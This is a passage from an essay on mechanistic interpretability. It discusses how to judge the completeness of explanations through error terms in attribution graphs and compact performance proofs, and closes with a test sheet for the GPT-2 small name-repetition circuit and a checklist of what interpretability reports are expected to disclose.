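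The definition assumes that something inside the model exists to be matched. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *ur-explanation*, an idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that it is unique. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid readings of one tiny network, which shows that the usual criteria may not single out the ur-explanation but doesn't refute its uniqueness.

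The standard is also hard to apply to a verbal explanation. The claim "John occurs twice" has to be translated into a list of numbers before anyone can compare it with activations, and if the translation is too flexible, almost any claim will match. Like the circuit scores, the comparison covers only the chosen inputs.

A copy of the whole network would match the original at every layer, so faithfulness can't be the only requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation compresses by capturing regularities, so that someone can reproduce or predict many observations from a short description. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand. In a companion paper, they judge methods by *explanatory virtues*, qualities such as simplicity that make one explanation better than another that fits the same data. The positional account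 of list retrieval was simpler than the one with three mechanisms, but it fitted long lists much less well, so a virtue can only decide between accounts that pass the same tests.

All this depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it, and accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. The shortest accurate account of such behaviour might be a very long list of rules, which could be complete and still give its reader little understanding.

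Hu and colleagues ask which inference a result supports: that information is present, that the network uses it, what a part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, or what stays the same across conditions. They do not propose an overall score, and one study may address only some of these inferences. For instance, visual category can be read from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. A list of every place where information can be read would therefore include more than the mechanism and would still leave out the mechanism's steps.

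### Measuring what is left unexplained

Two techniques quantify what an explanation leaves out. One measures how much of a particular answer passes through parts that nobody has described. The other measures how strong a guarantee about the network's performance the explanation supports.

Anthropic's researchers used the first in their 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a set of features to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added a correction, the *error term*. For one block and one token,

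$$m = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

where *m* is the block's real output, *f*<sub>i</sub> is how active feature *i* is, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers that the feature writes, and *e* is whatever the features fail to reproduce. In the resulting diagram, called an *attribution graph*, errors appear as points with effects but no causes.

With the errors included, the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly, because the errors are defined to make it do so. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is complete. Completeness depends on how much of the influence on the answer comes from the errors. Suppose two features add 2.0 and 1.0 to a logit difference, one error adds 0.8 and another subtracts 0.6. The errors contribute only 0.2 of the total of 3.2, or 6%, because they nearly cancel. Ignoring sign, they make up 1.4 of 4.4, or 32%, which is a better guide to how much the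 diagram leaves out.

The researchers scored both the influence on each point in the diagram and the influence along whole paths from prompt to answer. The path score is stricter. If 20% of the influence at every step comes from errors, only about a third of the influence along a five-step path avoids them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

An explanation with a small error share can still leave out much of the mechanism. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another, which is most of what needs explaining in the John-and-Mary task. A low error also doesn't show that anyone has interpreted the features correctly. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

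The other technique measures how much someone can prove about the network from the explanation. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. An explanation can shorten the work by showing that large groups of inputs must give the same result. However, the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs. The parts of the network that the explanation covers give the right answer a lead of 3 on 700 inputs and a lead of 1 on the other 300, and the rest of the network can change any lead by at most 2. The proof therefore guarantees a right answer only on the 700, which is an accuracy of at least 70%. If the network is always right, the 30-point gap measures what the explanation has failed to cover. A researcher who explains enough of the rest to reduce the possible change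 from 2 to 0.9 can raise the guarantee to 100%.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this use of proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They found that writing shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

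The later study of networks that combine shuffles shows how the measure can distinguish between explanations. Its new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations by Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues gave no useful guarantee.

A good explanation can still give a loose guarantee. If 20 undescribed parts can each change the lead by 0.1, the proof must allow for a total change of 2, in case every change is in the wrong direction. If the directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.45. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem of small errors adding up in tiny networks, and it gets worse in larger ones. A proof of this kind for GPT-2 small would have to bound the combined effect of the 118 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks outside the circuit.

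### The case for stopping earlier

Some researchers think complete explanations are the wrong goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They proposed choosing concrete problems, such as making a model safer, and judging interpretability methods by measured progress on them. Similarly, *Pando* (2026) scores tools by how much they improve predictions of a model's decisions.

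The strongest argument for accepting an incomplete explanation is how much work a complete one takes. Researchers have studied the John-and-Mary circuit for years and still can't predict how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" will fall when a sentence mentions Mary twice. Partial knowledge is often enough to act on. For example, a direction that reliably makes a model refuse dangerous requests may be useful even if nobody knows what else it does.

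Incomplete explanations usually fail under conditions that nobody tested. The positional account of list retrieval failed on long lists, and the edited network in Grant and colleagues' example gave the wrong answer in some contexts. In both cases, researchers could have predicted the failure from knowledge of the mechanism, but not from a score measured under the original conditions.

Testing more conditions, as a pragmatist might suggest, is a fair remedy when someone can list the conditions in advance, and it doesn't require a mechanism. It is less convincing when a system will receive inputs nobody has thought of, because a mechanism at least suggests where to look for failures. Mechanistic accounts are also limited by the conditions tested, though less so. The three-step account came from one family of prompts, and researchers needed further tests to find where it fails.

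How complete an explanation needs to be depends on how much the conditions of use will differ from the tested ones and how much harm an unforeseen failure would do. A correlation can be enough for a tool that suggests which training examples to inspect, but a claim that a model will never take some action, on any input, needs an explanation that has withstood attempts to disprove it.

### The completed sheet for GPT-2 small

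The sheet below gives the results for the repetition account, in which the model finds the repeated name and avoids it. It includes four tests that were not on the original sheet. "Not run" means that neither Wang and colleagues nor Nainani and colleagues report a result for the test as written.

| Test | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Mary is ahead | Ahead in 99.3% of prompts | Passed |
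| Failure: add "Mary had a good day" | Mary's lead falls below 1.78 | 1.23, and 3.64 with John in the sentence instead | Passed |
| Failure: add "Mary was happy" | Mary's lead falls below 1.78 | 2.12 | Failed |
| Failure: the same prompts, circuit alone | The circuit loses most of its lead too | 2.72 | Failed |
| Background: words between "John" and "Mary" | None | None | Not run |
| Intervention: S-inhibition outputs from the prompt about Anna | John is ahead | None | Not run |
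| Intervention: reverse the position signal | John is ahead | John ahead by 0.99 | Passed |
| Intervention: remove the name movers | Mary's lead mostly disappears | It fell by 5% | Failed |
| Side effect: use "store" twice | The model marks the second "store" as a repeat | None | Not run |

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it appears. Every rival explanation also passes the first. The reversed position signal supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, but the subject and recency accounts also include that claim. The threshold for the second test was set after Wang and colleagues had published their result.

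The failures also count against different things. The circuit alone did too well because the method of isolating it removed the signal about the second Mary. The result of removing the name movers refuted the bare three-step algorithm. Wang and colleagues then added the backup heads to their circuit, so the published circuit fits that result but didn't predict it.

Neither rival explanation does better, since both predicted that Mary would keep her full lead. The most likely explanation is a mixture that nobody has yet specified.

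This evidence supports at most a claim about the released GPT-2 small, on prompts from the 15 templates in which one name occurs once and the other twice. The claim is roughly that a signal about the position of the repeated name passes through the S-inhibition heads and shifts the name movers' attention towards the other name, and that this accounts for much of the model's preference for that name.

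That is a fairly good answer to the question "Why Mary rather than John?" on those prompts, and the part about the position signal is arguably a how-actually explanation. It is still a sketch, with the gaps that Wang and colleagues pointed out, and it doesn't predict how strongly the backup heads will respond. It also doesn't support the claims that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism, that the model understands who receives the drink, or that other language models work the same way.

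### What to disclose

A reader can check a verdict like this only if the report on the account gives enough information to redo it:

- **Scope.** Name the exact model and version, the family of prompts, the output measure and the question the account answers. "GPT-2 small ranks the right name higher" and "GPT-2 small writes the right name" are different behaviours.
- **Rivals.** List the accounts considered and the test that eliminated each one. If an account had no rival, say so, because a pass then means much less.
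- **Predictions.** Mark which ones came before the result, and keep the blanks.
- **Tests not run.** Give the reason. "We had no prediction" is a gap in the account, while "we had no time" is only a gap in the evidence.
- **Failed tests and controls.** Give the numbers. Without the scrambled-label control, Eftekharizadeh's best direction for reading a cue would have looked like a success.
- **Measurement choices.** State what replaced the missing parts, how the researcher averaged the scores and how widely they varied between prompts.
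- **The search.** Say how many sites, features or sets of heads the researcher tried before finding the one in the account, and whether the final test used new data.
- **The remainder.** Report the share of the effect that the account doesn't cover, and any parts left out on purpose.
- **Revisions.** Say what changed after a failed test. An account that gained its backup heads this way needs a new test that those heads could fail, such as predicting how much each will contribute when only one name mover is missing.
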